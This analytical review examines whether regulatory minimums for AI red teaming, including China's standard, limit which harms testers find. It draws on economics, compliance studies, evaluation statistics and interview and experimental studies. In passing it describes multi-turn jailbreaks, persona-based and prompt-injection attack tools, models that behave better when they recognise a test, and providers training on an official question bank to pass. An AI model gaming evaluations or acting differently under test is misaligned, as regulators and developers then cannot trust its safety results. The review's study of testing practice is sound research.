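If buyers can't judge quality and won't pay extra for it, good sellers have little reason to supply it, and quality can fall across the whole market. A minimum standard is one remedy, and in 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that it would help in a number of cases. Leland also concluded that an industry setting its own standard would probably set it too high. The companies that helped to draft China's standard are usually suspected of the opposite, although a high standard can suit established firms by keeping competitors out. Metzger, in a working paper for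 the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum may or may not be desirable, but rejected Leland's conclusion that such markets generally supply too little quality, based on different assumptions about suppliers' costs.

Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) most directly challenges the claim that a minimum becomes a ceiling. In its model, firms compete on both quality and price, and better quality has a higher fixed cost. A minimum standard leads even the high-quality firms, which already exceed it, to raise their quality further. The standard forces low-quality firms to improve, which makes the products more alike and price competition stronger, so the high-quality firms improve to set their products apart again. They don't fully succeed, so prices fall relative to quality and all consumers gain.

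Other models show that the result depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, modelled firms that compete on quantity instead of price and found that a mild minimum always lowered total welfare. Pezzino modelled three firms competing on quantity and found that a minimum raised average quality, in contrast to earlier results for more than two firms competing on price.

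It is hard to say which of these markets AI resembles. More importantly, the firms in Ronnen's model profit from better quality because buyers respond to it, but few buyers of AI can tell how long a developer spent looking for an unlisted harm. A developer that wanted to stand out would more likely make its model faster or better at writing code. Ronnen's argument applies best where someone publishes comparable results on harms outside the rule.

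### Vague duties and precise ones

The companies in these arguments all test in earnest, even if too little, but others may set up a procedure mainly to have one. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) argues that this happened with American civil rights law. The law was broad and ambiguous, so managers largely decided what compliance meant, and they often produced policies and training programmes that did little about discrimination. Courts then treated the existence of those programmes as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

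Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from such procedures. Judges were most likely to do so when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe. How hard a developer looked for harms it had not thought of is similarly unobservable, and a judge or regulator would find it much easier to confirm that the developer had a red team.

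This mechanism is an argument against leaving the minimum undefined. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (2024) raised this objection to the Biden order in *Red Teaming AI*, warning that a loosely defined exercise gives companies "a superficial way to self-certify their products". A system might look free of discrimination only because nobody had asked the red team to test for it. But they also warned that overly prescriptive targets would confine testers to risks people had already anticipated. Even a narrow list is an improvement for a company that would otherwise have run a token exercise, as it was for company C, which tested for nothing until a rule required it to.

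Making the rule precise solves one problem but can create another. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish failing to carry out a policy from carrying it out faithfully without achieving its purpose. A developer that promises red teaming and does none fails in the first way, while one that runs every required prompt and misses the dangerous behaviour fails in the second, which Bromley and Powell consider more common and more consequential. They add that monitoring work of doubtful value often diverts resources from an organisation's main goals.

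Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argues that preventing sham compliance with a standard can make real compliance less effective at achieving the standard's goals. Wijen studies voluntary sustainability standards, such as those for timber, fish and coffee, where outsiders struggle to see what producers do and to trace the effects. To prevent sham compliance, standard-setters write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. Such rules suit some circumstances badly and leave companies little room for judgement, so a producer can comply fully and achieve little. Outsiders face the same difficulties with AI testing, so the trade-off probably applies there too. Wijen thinks standard-setters can reduce it, though not remove it, if companies come to share a standard's goals and the rules allow for local differences.

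Companies will not all respond alike to a regulatory minimum. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. Under identical pressure, firms' practices departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons, and in some firms nobody had planned this. A testing programme can likewise be narrow because the company decided to do the minimum or because nobody coordinated anything else.

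### When the score is the target

A precise rule often includes a number, and that number can become a poor measure once people have to reach it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in monetary policy that a pattern seen in past data tends to break down once people try to use it for control (Goodhart, 2006). *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more general version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the idea to compliance, where companies may work towards the metric instead of the outcome it was meant to track. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of a classifier tuned to pass a test of equal treatment between groups while still discriminating through a proxy.

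*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes conditions under which pursuing an imperfect measure stays useful despite Goodhart's law. We can treat a safety score as real safety plus an error. If extreme values are more common in real safety than in the error, selecting for ever higher scores still tends to favor safer models. If they are more common in the error, the top scores come mostly from error, so selection gradually becomes useless and can even become harmful.

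Some people create the error on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. A provider could do something similar under China's standard by training its model on the same question bank from which it draws the official sample.

Even if nobody cheats, a model can reach a 90% pass mark while failing every question on several risks. The smallest bank the standard suggests has 2,000 questions. If the less heavily tested risks have their minimum of 20 questions each, each makes up 1% of that bank. A model that fails every question on nine of these risks and passes all the others fails 180 questions out of 2,000, for a score of 91%.

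The official test draws 1,000 questions at random, and the model passes if at most 100 of its answers are unacceptable. With nine failed risks, the draw includes on average 90 of the 180 bad questions, with a standard deviation of about 6.4, so the model passes about 95% of the time. With ten failed risks it passes about half the time, and with eleven about 9%. The standard also requires a second draw for automatic checks. If those checks agree with the human judges, the model with nine failed risks passes both rounds about 90% of the time.

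Those nine could be the seven violations of other people's rights, including danger to health, and the two failings in sensitive services. The separate refusal test might not catch the problem, because its question bank need not cover those risks.

Real models rarely fail every question on one subject and none on another, and ordinary mistakes also count towards the failures allowed. If the model also failed 2% of the other questions, it could still fail seven whole risks and pass a single draw about 97% of the time. The provider's choice of questions matters more. If it spread the 2,000 questions evenly over all 31 risks, each risk would make up about 3% of the bank, and a model could fail three completely and still be more likely than not to pass. The calculation shows what the pass mark permits. A provider that checked its results by risk would immediately notice nine complete failures,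 but it wouldn't have to fix them to pass.

Pooling scores across areas lets a strong score in one make up for a weak one in another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes a separate gate for each area to prevent this.

### How much a clean result can prove

A model might instead pass with no harmful answers. Whether testers can then safely stop depends on how rare the harm is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much this result should change someone's mind.

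The calculation compares two possibilities: the model gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate p, or at some lower, acceptable rate s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds one gave to the unacceptable rate beforehand by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. For n independent prompts with no harmful answer, it is

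[(1 − p) / (1 − s)]ⁿ.

Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. If the unacceptable rate is 1 harmful answer in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean result (no harmful answers) has a probability of about 59% at the first rate and 77% at the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. After a clean result, someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should still put the chance of the unacceptable rate at about 44%, down from 50%.

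The same prompts are much better at ruling out a common harm. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 200, a clean result lowers the chance that the system has the unacceptable rate from 50% to about 7%. At those rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer would be. Kaur uses this to argue against people who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

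The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm:

| Reduction in the odds of an unacceptable rate | 1 harmful answer in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half | 138 prompts | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| To a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| To a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The bottom row would suit a regulator who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who considered releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. No single number of prompts can suit every harm. After 1,000 clean answers, a developer has probably tested enough for a common harm but has learned almost nothing about a very rare one.

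In China's test, the draw includes only about ten questions on a risk that has the minimum 20. By Kaur's formula, ten clean answers give a likelihood ratio of 0.58 even when comparing failure rates of 10% and 5%. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.995, so the answers barely help distinguish between them.

Real test sets are weaker still, because many of their prompts are variations on one another. If the prompts come in groups of 25 similar ones, with a modest correlation within each group, the set gives only as much information as a set of independent prompts less than a third its size. Kaur also points out that a clean result puts no limit on harm in situations unlike the test unless there is a reason to think the two are connected. This is clearest for unlisted harms. For example, a model's passing any number of questions about bomb-making is no reason to be confident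 in its medical advice.

Skilled testers can do far better than a fixed list because they adapt each attempt to what they learned from the last one. Kaur treats each whole adaptive attack as one trial. Suppose testers running such an attack would find the harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. With a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to produce equally strong evidence.

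The advantage depends on how well a campaign distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, which a high attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce a harmful response) does not guarantee. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than one failure of the more discriminating campaign. Kaur invented these percentages to show how the formula works. To measure the success rate against flawed models, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the flaw, and Kaur finds that almost no developers report the result. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

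Even so, the comparison shows a problem with setting minimums in prompts. A hundred connected messages from one expert count as a single campaign, and a second begins only if the expert starts afresh or someone else takes over. Under a rule that requires 1,000 answers, those hundred messages would meet at most a tenth of the requirement, while 1,000 routine questions would meet all of it. A company with a fixed budget would have a reason to dismiss the expert and buy routine questions instead.

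## What people who do red teaming report

Testers know what their managers told them to look for, and sometimes why they had to stop. Ren and colleagues use interviews with people in China to argue that regulatory minimums act as a ceiling on which harms are found. The interviews are good evidence that some teams search narrowly. The evidence that regulation narrowed the search is much weaker, because it comes from three participants, only one of whom describes a list that came from the government.

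### Who took part

Ren and colleagues found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. All the participants had handled harmful content generated by AI. The researchers excluded two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because that work concerned defective textiles and not harm to users. They revised their questions after two interviews. The other 15 interviews lasted between 26 and 102 minutes and averaged 46.

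Six of those 15 participants worked at technology companies, two at independent testing firms and two on government projects. The other five were university researchers, who usually have no product that must satisfy a regulator. More than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year. People this new to the job can describe the current list in detail, but they have probably never seen their team work without it.

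Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts without a fixed scheme, compared their labels and settled disagreements by discussion. They grouped the resulting 266 labels into 31 categories and then into broader themes. They also used a model from media studies that sorts influences on people's work into five levels, from the individual to the whole society. They kept the individual and organisational levels, added technology, and dropped social institutions, the level where a regulator would most naturally belong. They could still notice regulation when participants mentioned it, but they had no separate level for it. If a manager narrowed a test because of a law, the decision would probably count as an organisational factor.

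None of the sample interview questions in the paper is about regulation or what a team tested before a rule applied. China's current standard took effect in the month the paper appeared, so the participants were describing work under earlier rules.

### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues name three organisational dynamics that keep red teams from finding harms or getting them fixed.

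One reported problem is resistance to red teaming. Eleven participants said that red teaming started after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes. A tester at an outsourcing firm recalled the boss hinting on the fifth day of one exercise that "we needed to let the blue team win" (the defenders). Another contractor's team broke into an AI weather-forecasting system through a back door and paused its sensors. Leaders at first liked the team's fabricated weather disasters, which they thought might attract attention on social media. Later they furiously ordered the attacks to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

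Inertia is when testers find little because they have become predictable. One university researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs where the developers expect them. A manager told another tester to be imaginative and avoid attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. If the engineers haven't fixed them, a team that follows this advice won't find out.

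Ren and colleagues describe "mediocracy", the dynamic that concerns regulation, in two ways. In their findings, it means that an organisation looks only for the harms that outside authorities require it to find. In their discussion, it means that the organisation has already found the harms and is willing to act, but fixes only the worst. A company could do either without the other, for example by testing only for required harms but fixing everything it found. Both practices are bad for users, but only the narrow search limits which harms a company finds.

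### Three accounts of compliance

One participant worked at a large social media company, testing a bot that writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four team members was responsible for a different set of keywords that the bot must not use. They met to coordinate, but the participant said "our discussions are limited to the assigned keywords", and they had no broader goal to discuss.

This is clear evidence of a narrow search, but the origin of the list is less clear. Ren and colleagues present the case as an example of regulatory compliance, but elsewhere describe the same tester as following a checklist provided by managers. The list may well come from the government, since Chinese rules require providers to keep a keyword library. It might also include words that the company avoids for commercial reasons. The tester, who was responsible for about a quarter of the list, may not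 have known where it came from.

The link to government is strongest for the outside expert who tested a government-built chatbot, because government agencies helped compile the list of sensitive terms. But a government testing its own chatbot is an odd example of a company doing the minimum to satisfy a regulator. This expert was also the tester whose manager demanded imagination and new methods of attack. The exercise covered a narrow range of harms but gave testers a fair amount of freedom in how to look for them. The expert didn't describe any point at which enough testing had been done.

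An engineer at an e-commerce company said it would "aim to be the second least" compliant in its industry, because the safest company would sacrifice customer experience and the least compliant would attract attention. Safety violations were common in the industry, the engineer said, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out.

Ren and colleagues treat this as the attitude of a firm that does the minimum. But a firm that wants to be second least compliant is probably falling short of the minimum rather than stopping at it. If a rule requires 1,000 test questions, the least compliant company asks 200, and the regulator punishes only that company, the engineer's company would ask slightly more than 200. Raising the requirement to 2,000 would not change that unless the worst competitor responded, but inspecting every company would make a large difference. The written minimum in this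 example sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the company's testing, because the company's real target is its worst competitor.

The engineer's remark is also weak evidence of company policy. Ren and colleagues note that it was ironic, and they don't report that anyone else at the company confirmed it. The engineer may have been accurately describing what executives had decided, or joking about them out of frustration.

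These three accounts support the claim that some organisations test what is on a list, but they provide almost no evidence about whether organisations stop once they have done a required amount of testing. None of the three people describes a company that did this, and no participant quoted in the paper mentions a legally required number of prompts or a regulator's pass mark.

Ren and colleagues write that organisations with regulatory duties "often" behave this way. They give counts for other findings, such as how many participants said testing came late, but not for this one. Even a count would be a poor guide to the industry, because the group was small and participants recruited one another.

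### Teams that did more

The paper also describes organisations that took more care. An engineer on a psychological therapy app said that when a tester showed signs of distress, the team offered to talk face to face and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The team saw this as a duty to people helping with the test.

This shows that the team cared about more than regulatory approval, and Ren and colleagues offer it as a hopeful contrast to box-ticking. It doesn't show that the team tested for harms beyond those listed, because it concerns only how the team treated test users.

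A better counterexample comes from another part of the interviews, where a product manager at a company that makes AI for schools said the team also aimed to test for misleading content that it would call "not good" rather than harmful, because its users were children. This is a stated aim rather than a record of tests, but it goes beyond looking for obvious harms. A tester on a makeup and clothing app also described simulating floods of users and weak network connections. Those tests were probably more about quality than safety, but they show that a company can test for many things because its product has to work.

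Two university researchers said that testers like them report their findings directly to regulators. Ren and colleagues say industry largely avoids doing this. The contrast is plausible, since a company that reports a flaw may have to delay its product, while a researcher loses nothing by reporting one. But testers who report their findings haven't necessarily searched widely, since an academic could report every result from a very narrow test.

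### Regulators, launch dates and managers

The participants describe several sources of pressure, and most would exist without a safety law.

| Participant | What limited the testing | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tester at a social media company | An assigned set of keywords | Managers; any link to regulation is unclear |
| Expert testing a government chatbot | A list of sensitive terms | Government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion |
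| Engineer at an e-commerce company | The aim of being second least compliant | Shareholder interests, competitors and weak enforcement |
| Tester at an outsourcing firm | A hint to let the defenders win | The tester's boss |
| Contractor on a weather system | An order to stop attacking | Leaders angered by the attacks |
| University researcher | Predictable choices of attack | Familiarity with how developers trained the model |

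If the government withdrew its rules, the outsourcing firm's boss would presumably still want the defenders to win, and the weather system's leaders would still dislike learning that its design was flawed. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ali and colleagues of corporate AI ethics work, which also found that pressure to launch products was an obstacle.

Regulation can add to launch pressure, for example if a company has to pass an assessment before releasing its product. The boss who wanted the defenders to win was worried about "trouble later on", but the tester didn't say whether that meant a regulator's questions or weeks of extra work.

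Private companies also set minimums. The makeup app at first failed to meet Apple's App Store standards, and the tester said this caused a lot of pressure. The team joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. A company can therefore have a required standard, a deadline and a manager eager to pass even when no regulator is involved.

Ren and colleagues also point to competition. Large companies that entered the market early have more computing power and staff to spend on security. Companies trying to catch up put their limited resources into making the model more capable. The e-commerce engineer thought that for these companies, security meant little more than avoiding mistakes and keeping user traffic. Such a company might do very little testing under any rule, and possibly less without one.

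To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed people doing similar work without the regulation. The five academics come closest, but they also have no launch date, shareholders or boss who has promised a product to a client. If their testing is broader, any of those differences could explain it. Testers who had worked for the same company before and after a rule took effect could provide better evidence, but many of these participants were too new to the field for that.

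### Averse to harm, or to being caught

Ren and colleagues describe the result of regulatory checks as "a risk-averse, checkbox-driven culture of compliance". "Risk-averse" could mean that a company fears its product will hurt someone, or that it fears people will find out about the harm.

A company that fears harming people and one that fears only being caught would both test for a harm that a regulator checks, but they would treat other harms differently. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends expensive loans to people who mention losing their jobs, no AI rule names this harm, and no single customer would notice the pattern. The first company would want to test for it, while the second would have no reason to and might prefer not to know, since a written finding could later become evidence against it.

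If the engineer described it accurately, the e-commerce company accepts a fairly high risk of harming users in exchange for a better customer experience, and avoids only the risk of attracting a regulator's attention. The boss who wanted the defenders to win may have been similar. Calling such organisations risk-averse makes them sound too cautious, when the complaint is that they aren't cautious enough about harm.

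Fear of being caught can also make a company test more widely, depending on who might catch it. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that developers invest in testing before release because they don't want people to "find faults in my system in the first week". Users can also complain about harms that aren't on a required list. But fear of embarrassment can also lead organisations to rig tests. Singh and colleagues cite examples collected by Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teaming, such as organisations taking certain machines offline before testers arrived.

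### Narrow lists without a regulator

If regulation were the main reason for narrow testing, people it doesn't cover should search more widely. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* offers a partial check, because most of its participants were academics who built or reused collections of red-teaming prompts. The interviewers identified 107 suitable people from public datasets and research papers and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The participants were based in eight countries, including the United States, Germany, Spain and China.

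Ten of them reused existing datasets and generally adopted the categories of harm along with the prompts. One used BeaverTails, which has 14 categories, and found that its hundred or more harmful actions were mostly rewordings of the same few. Reuse was sensible because few datasets existed when some participants began, and using the same one as earlier researchers made results comparable. But it had much the same effect as an official list. The interviewers found that participants rarely challenged a definition of harm once it was part of a dataset.

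Participants who made their own datasets also narrowed what they tested. One team working on social stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested single prompts rather than longer conversations, although one participant's research had shown that a model might refuse to explain bomb-making when asked directly but give detailed instructions over several turns. No participant reported red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

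No regulator imposed any of these limits. This matters for the ceiling claim because it suggests that U₀, the number of unlisted harms a team would test without a rule, may be small. Without its keyword list, the social media team might have explored freely, or it might have downloaded someone else's list. The comparison is imperfect because a doctoral student trying to publish a paper has different incentives from a company about to release a chatbot.

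Regulation appears in these interviews mainly as a reason to start testing. A doctoral student in Spain wanted to assess whether models met the EU AI Act's requirements. The student chose 22 risk categories in advance and held sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque. Most red-teaming datasets are in English, so testing in Basque could reveal failures that the usual prompts would miss. The law seems to have prompted extra testing, but the interviewers warn that categories chosen in advance can miss unexpected harms. Another participant studied real users' attempts to trick a chatbot and sorted them into six types only after seeing them. Sorting afterwards leaves more room for unexpected types, but the categories depend more on the researcher's judgement.

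The study's review of earlier literature includes a remark that red teaming tends to favour risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or attract public controversy. The study's 22 participants did not report this.

### What American testers said in 2023

Singh and colleagues' interviews are closer to commercial practice. The team, from the research institute Data & Society and the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, interviewed 26 people from industry, government, universities and public red-teaming events. They recruited interviewees through their own networks and participants' recommendations. Nearly all the interviews took place between August and December 2023. President Biden signed the order on AI during that period, and the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so the interviewees were mostly describing work that no AI law required.

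A practitioner at a technology company liked having a set of known harms to check because it helped testers work out what could go wrong. But even when organisers encouraged people to go beyond the list, the practitioner said, "they often lean back on that list" and report more examples from the same categories. Testers may do this without having decided to do the minimum, simply because it is easier to think of another example of a harm somebody has described than to think of a new harm.

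Others preferred open instructions for this reason. An industry specialist in AI safety hoped that people given less structure would find harms the organisers hadn't considered. Will Pearce, who works in cybersecurity, said real red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered", and complained that much of what companies called red teaming was routine scanning they should have done earlier.

One specialist's team did full red teaming only for major releases, because doing it for every small change would be expensive and slow down experiments. A legal minimum that covered minor updates might lead such a company to test them more. Contract testers said that those who had signed confidentiality agreements often decided not to raise a safety issue with the company, because they feared they would then be unable to discuss it publicly. The company might therefore never learn of the harm, even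 if its testers had searched widely.

The practitioner who liked lists came closest to describing crowding out, in a comment about the work that follows red teaming. After testers find a problem, the company has to measure how often it happens before deciding what to do. The practitioner explained that prioritizing some measurements means "delaying measurements of other things", and delaying the repairs that depend on them. Singh and colleagues add that regulation or standards might set those priorities. A rule could plausibly slow work on unlisted harms this way, but the practitioner was talking about priorities in general and didn't report that a regulation had caused a delay.

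The American interviews and the study of dataset builders both show that testing is often narrow, but neither shows that regulation is the cause. In both, the same narrowing occurred where no rule required it. The American interviews are also three years old, and companies now face binding rules in the EU and California, so testers interviewed today could say more about what those rules changed.

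Opinion surveys are less useful. Ren and colleagues cite one in which 98% of leading experts agreed that companies developing highly capable AI should take precautions such as assessing risks before release and engaging outside red teams. People who agree on that can still disagree about how much testing is enough, and their answers don't show what their employers do.

### Testing scoped by lawyers

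Some testing takes its scope from the law by design. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), a short notice from an international law firm, describes using "law and regulation as a grounding framework" for adversarial tests of generative AI. The tests are meant to find legal and compliance risks before they cause trouble for the client. DLA Piper developed the method in 2024 and bases its lessons on work with its own clients. It sells this service, so its claim that many organisations now ask how and when to do adversarial testing, rather than whether to, is partly advertising.

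Companies can buy red teaming with a mainly legal scope, such as DLA Piper's, but they don't necessarily do less of other kinds as a result. DLA Piper presents legal red teaming as a complement to technical testing, and adding it to an existing programme may reveal harms that a company's engineers had overlooked. The risk that regulatory minimums will limit which harms are found is greater if a company has only one testing budget and spends it on legal red teaming.

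## Experiments on how instructions shape the harms found

Testers receive a regulator's list of harms as instructions, usually written by a manager or a contractor. An experiment that varies only the instructions can separate their effect from that of deadlines and anxious managers. Feffer and colleagues published such an experiment with AI attackers in November 2026 and found that naming a harm more precisely sometimes makes attacks more successful and sometimes less. But they measured how often attacks worked, while the claim that regulatory minimums act as a ceiling is about how many different harms testers find.

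### How instructions vary in practice

Before running the experiment, the team reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them carried out by people and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrow its subject is, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it:

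- the testers' expertise
- the system they attack and how they reach it
- what they may do
- their role
- how someone judges the results
- the format of their reports
- limits on time or attempts
- whether they all work at once
- what they get in return

Some testers had thirty minutes and others had two weeks. In one exercise, the instructions were to make the AI "behave badly", while in others they covered a single risk, broken down into categories.

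The review classes 21 of the exercises carried out by people as aimed at specific categories of harm and five as open-ended, so working from a list of harms is normal.

### The 2026 experiment

Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to target three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, making 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attack prompts for each version and refined them automatically. Sending these prompts to five target models produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

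To separate the influences on success, the team fitted a statistical model of this form, where p is the probability that an attack succeeds:

log[p / (1 − p)] = constant + precision + examples + definitions + length + (kind of harm) + (template) + (target model)

The terms in brackets let the starting odds differ between kinds of harm, original templates and target models. Without them, an instruction might look effective only because one target was easy to attack.

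Overall, the attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time at the least precise level, 16.1% at the middle level and 17.3% at the most precise. The pattern was different for each kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Least precise | Middle | Most precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of autonomy: 19.2% | Misuse of intellectual property: 18.9% | A long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*: 15.3% |
| Physical | Physical harm: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Instructions for making the poison ricin: 12.5% |
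| Psychological | Psychological harm: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | A particular method of self-harm: 22.7% |

The recovery at the most precise level came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two harms, success fell at each step. One reason may be that precise requests set off refusals. GLM-5.2, the largest target, gave harmful replies to 13.9% of the attacks based on "physical harm" but to only about 5% once the instructions named loss of life or ricin. Yet on another target, Mistral-Small, success on physical harm rose with precision, from 11.5% to 15.7%. A regulator who names a harm precisely may therefore help or hinder testers in finding it, depending partly on how well the developer has already guarded against it.

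The levels also differ in more than precision. That row moves from autonomy to copyright, so the fall may only mean that these models are more careful about copyright than about telling users what to do. Each kind of harm had only one example at the most precise level.

### Examples and definitions

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower with explicit definitions of harm (15.1%) than without them (18.7%). It was also lower for medium-length instructions (14.9%) than for short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may make the target refuse.

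The evidence on definitions is weak because the researchers compared the two templates that had them, Meta's and the AI Security Institute's, with the three that didn't, instead of adding or removing definitions. Meta's template also told testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages to 30 words, which could easily make attacks weaker. One first attempt based on it was "I'm feeling really maxed out."

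The labels are also questionable. The study classifies Anthropic's template as having no definition, but at least one rewritten version of it in the "no definition" group defines copyright harm in full.

When the team repeated the experiment with a more capable attacker, the effects were in the same directions. When the analysis also allowed for differences between templates, the effects of precision and length were statistically significant, but those of examples and definitions no longer were.

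Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of target model. Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and switching to a different target model by a factor of 1.31, neither of which is large. The four properties of the instructions accounted for about 6% of the variation in results. Adding the kind of harm, the template and the target model raised this to only about 10%.

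### Success and breadth

Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". That is surely right, but it would be true whatever the success rates were. Success rates also don't measure the variety of failures found, since a rate of 20% could mean that a hundred attacks produced twenty versions of one failure or twenty different failures.

The attackers didn't always stick to their instructions either. Some with instructions about copyright asked how to make LSD. Under the written scoring guide, an attack succeeds if the reply breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines, whether or not it contains the harm in the instructions. So the successes probably include some unlisted harms, which nobody has counted. The team plans to share the attacks and replies on request, and sorting the successes by harm would be an easy first test of the ceiling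 claim.

The study could not test whether testers stop once they reach a required minimum, because every version of the instructions got exactly 100 prompts and no condition carried a legal penalty.

Other automated experiments have measured success and variety separately. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI attacker a description of a person to imitate. Imitating a "historical revisionist" raised the average success rate from 15.3% to 25.7%, but made the prompts slightly more alike. Newly generated descriptions of ordinary users produced the most varied prompts, but with a success rate of only 16.0%. Generated descriptions of expert testers improved both measures, so there isn't always a trade-off. The variety measure counts repeated words, however, so two differently worded requests for the same bomb recipe would score as diverse.

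*AutoPI* (2026) describes a tool for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The tool uses a list of 34 attack techniques and can optimize for either the number of techniques used or the success rate. When optimizing for the number of techniques, it succeeded with 31, compared with 22 for the best of three rival tools. But it succeeded in only 74% of test scenarios, compared with 87% when optimizing for success rate.

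The list contains attack techniques rather than harms, but the result shows that a list can widen a search if the goal is to cover every item. The rival tools also succeeded with the three techniques that *AutoPI* missed, so together the tools covered the whole list.

### People with specific and open instructions

In the best-known comparison involving human testers, Google's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model. Instructions generated from a template specified which rule each person should try to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group. Testers chose the topic themselves.

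The researchers then compared these conversations with those from two earlier exercises they describe as more open-ended, Anthropic's exercise with paid crowdworkers and the DEF CON competition. They also included conversations that ordinary users of a Google system had flagged as undesirable. Software sorted a sample of up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups by subject. The figures below show six of these groups as shares of each sample, calculated from the published counts.

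| Subject of conversation | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 13% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

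Weidinger and colleagues conclude that testers given open instructions cluster in different areas rather than covering more ground. The counts partly support this. The three largest subjects took up similar shares of the STAR sample (56%) and Anthropic's (52%), and a smaller share at DEF CON (43%). But DEF CON participants had a list of 21 vulnerabilities to look for, so only Anthropic's exercise was really open.

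STAR's testers also barely touched some subjects that others explored. Only seven of their sampled conversations fell into the group on personal and financial data, compared with 494 at DEF CON. Google's instructions concerned other harms, so the ceiling claim would predict this gap. The comparison can't establish the cause, because the exercises used different people and models, and the researchers acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of varying the instructions experimentally. The groups also reflect what people talked about, so they don't show which attacks worked.

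The last column is the most worrying for both approaches because the two subjects that made up over 40% of users' flagged conversations hardly appeared in any of the exercises. Users may have flagged some of those conversations for unhelpful answers rather than harm, and STAR's testers couldn't upload documents as users sometimes can. Still, an open brief didn't lead testers to the problems users were reporting.

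Specific instructions also revealed a pattern that vaguer ones might not have. Weidinger and colleagues assigned combinations of race and gender, and found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Looking at race and gender separately had not shown this.

Categories can also give people ideas. Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to attack a model freely, then with fixed risk categories and attack styles, and finally with personas they wrote themselves. One participant wished the categories had been available from the start. Everyone did the sessions in the same order, and the last was three times as long as each of the others, so practice and extra time could explain any improvement.

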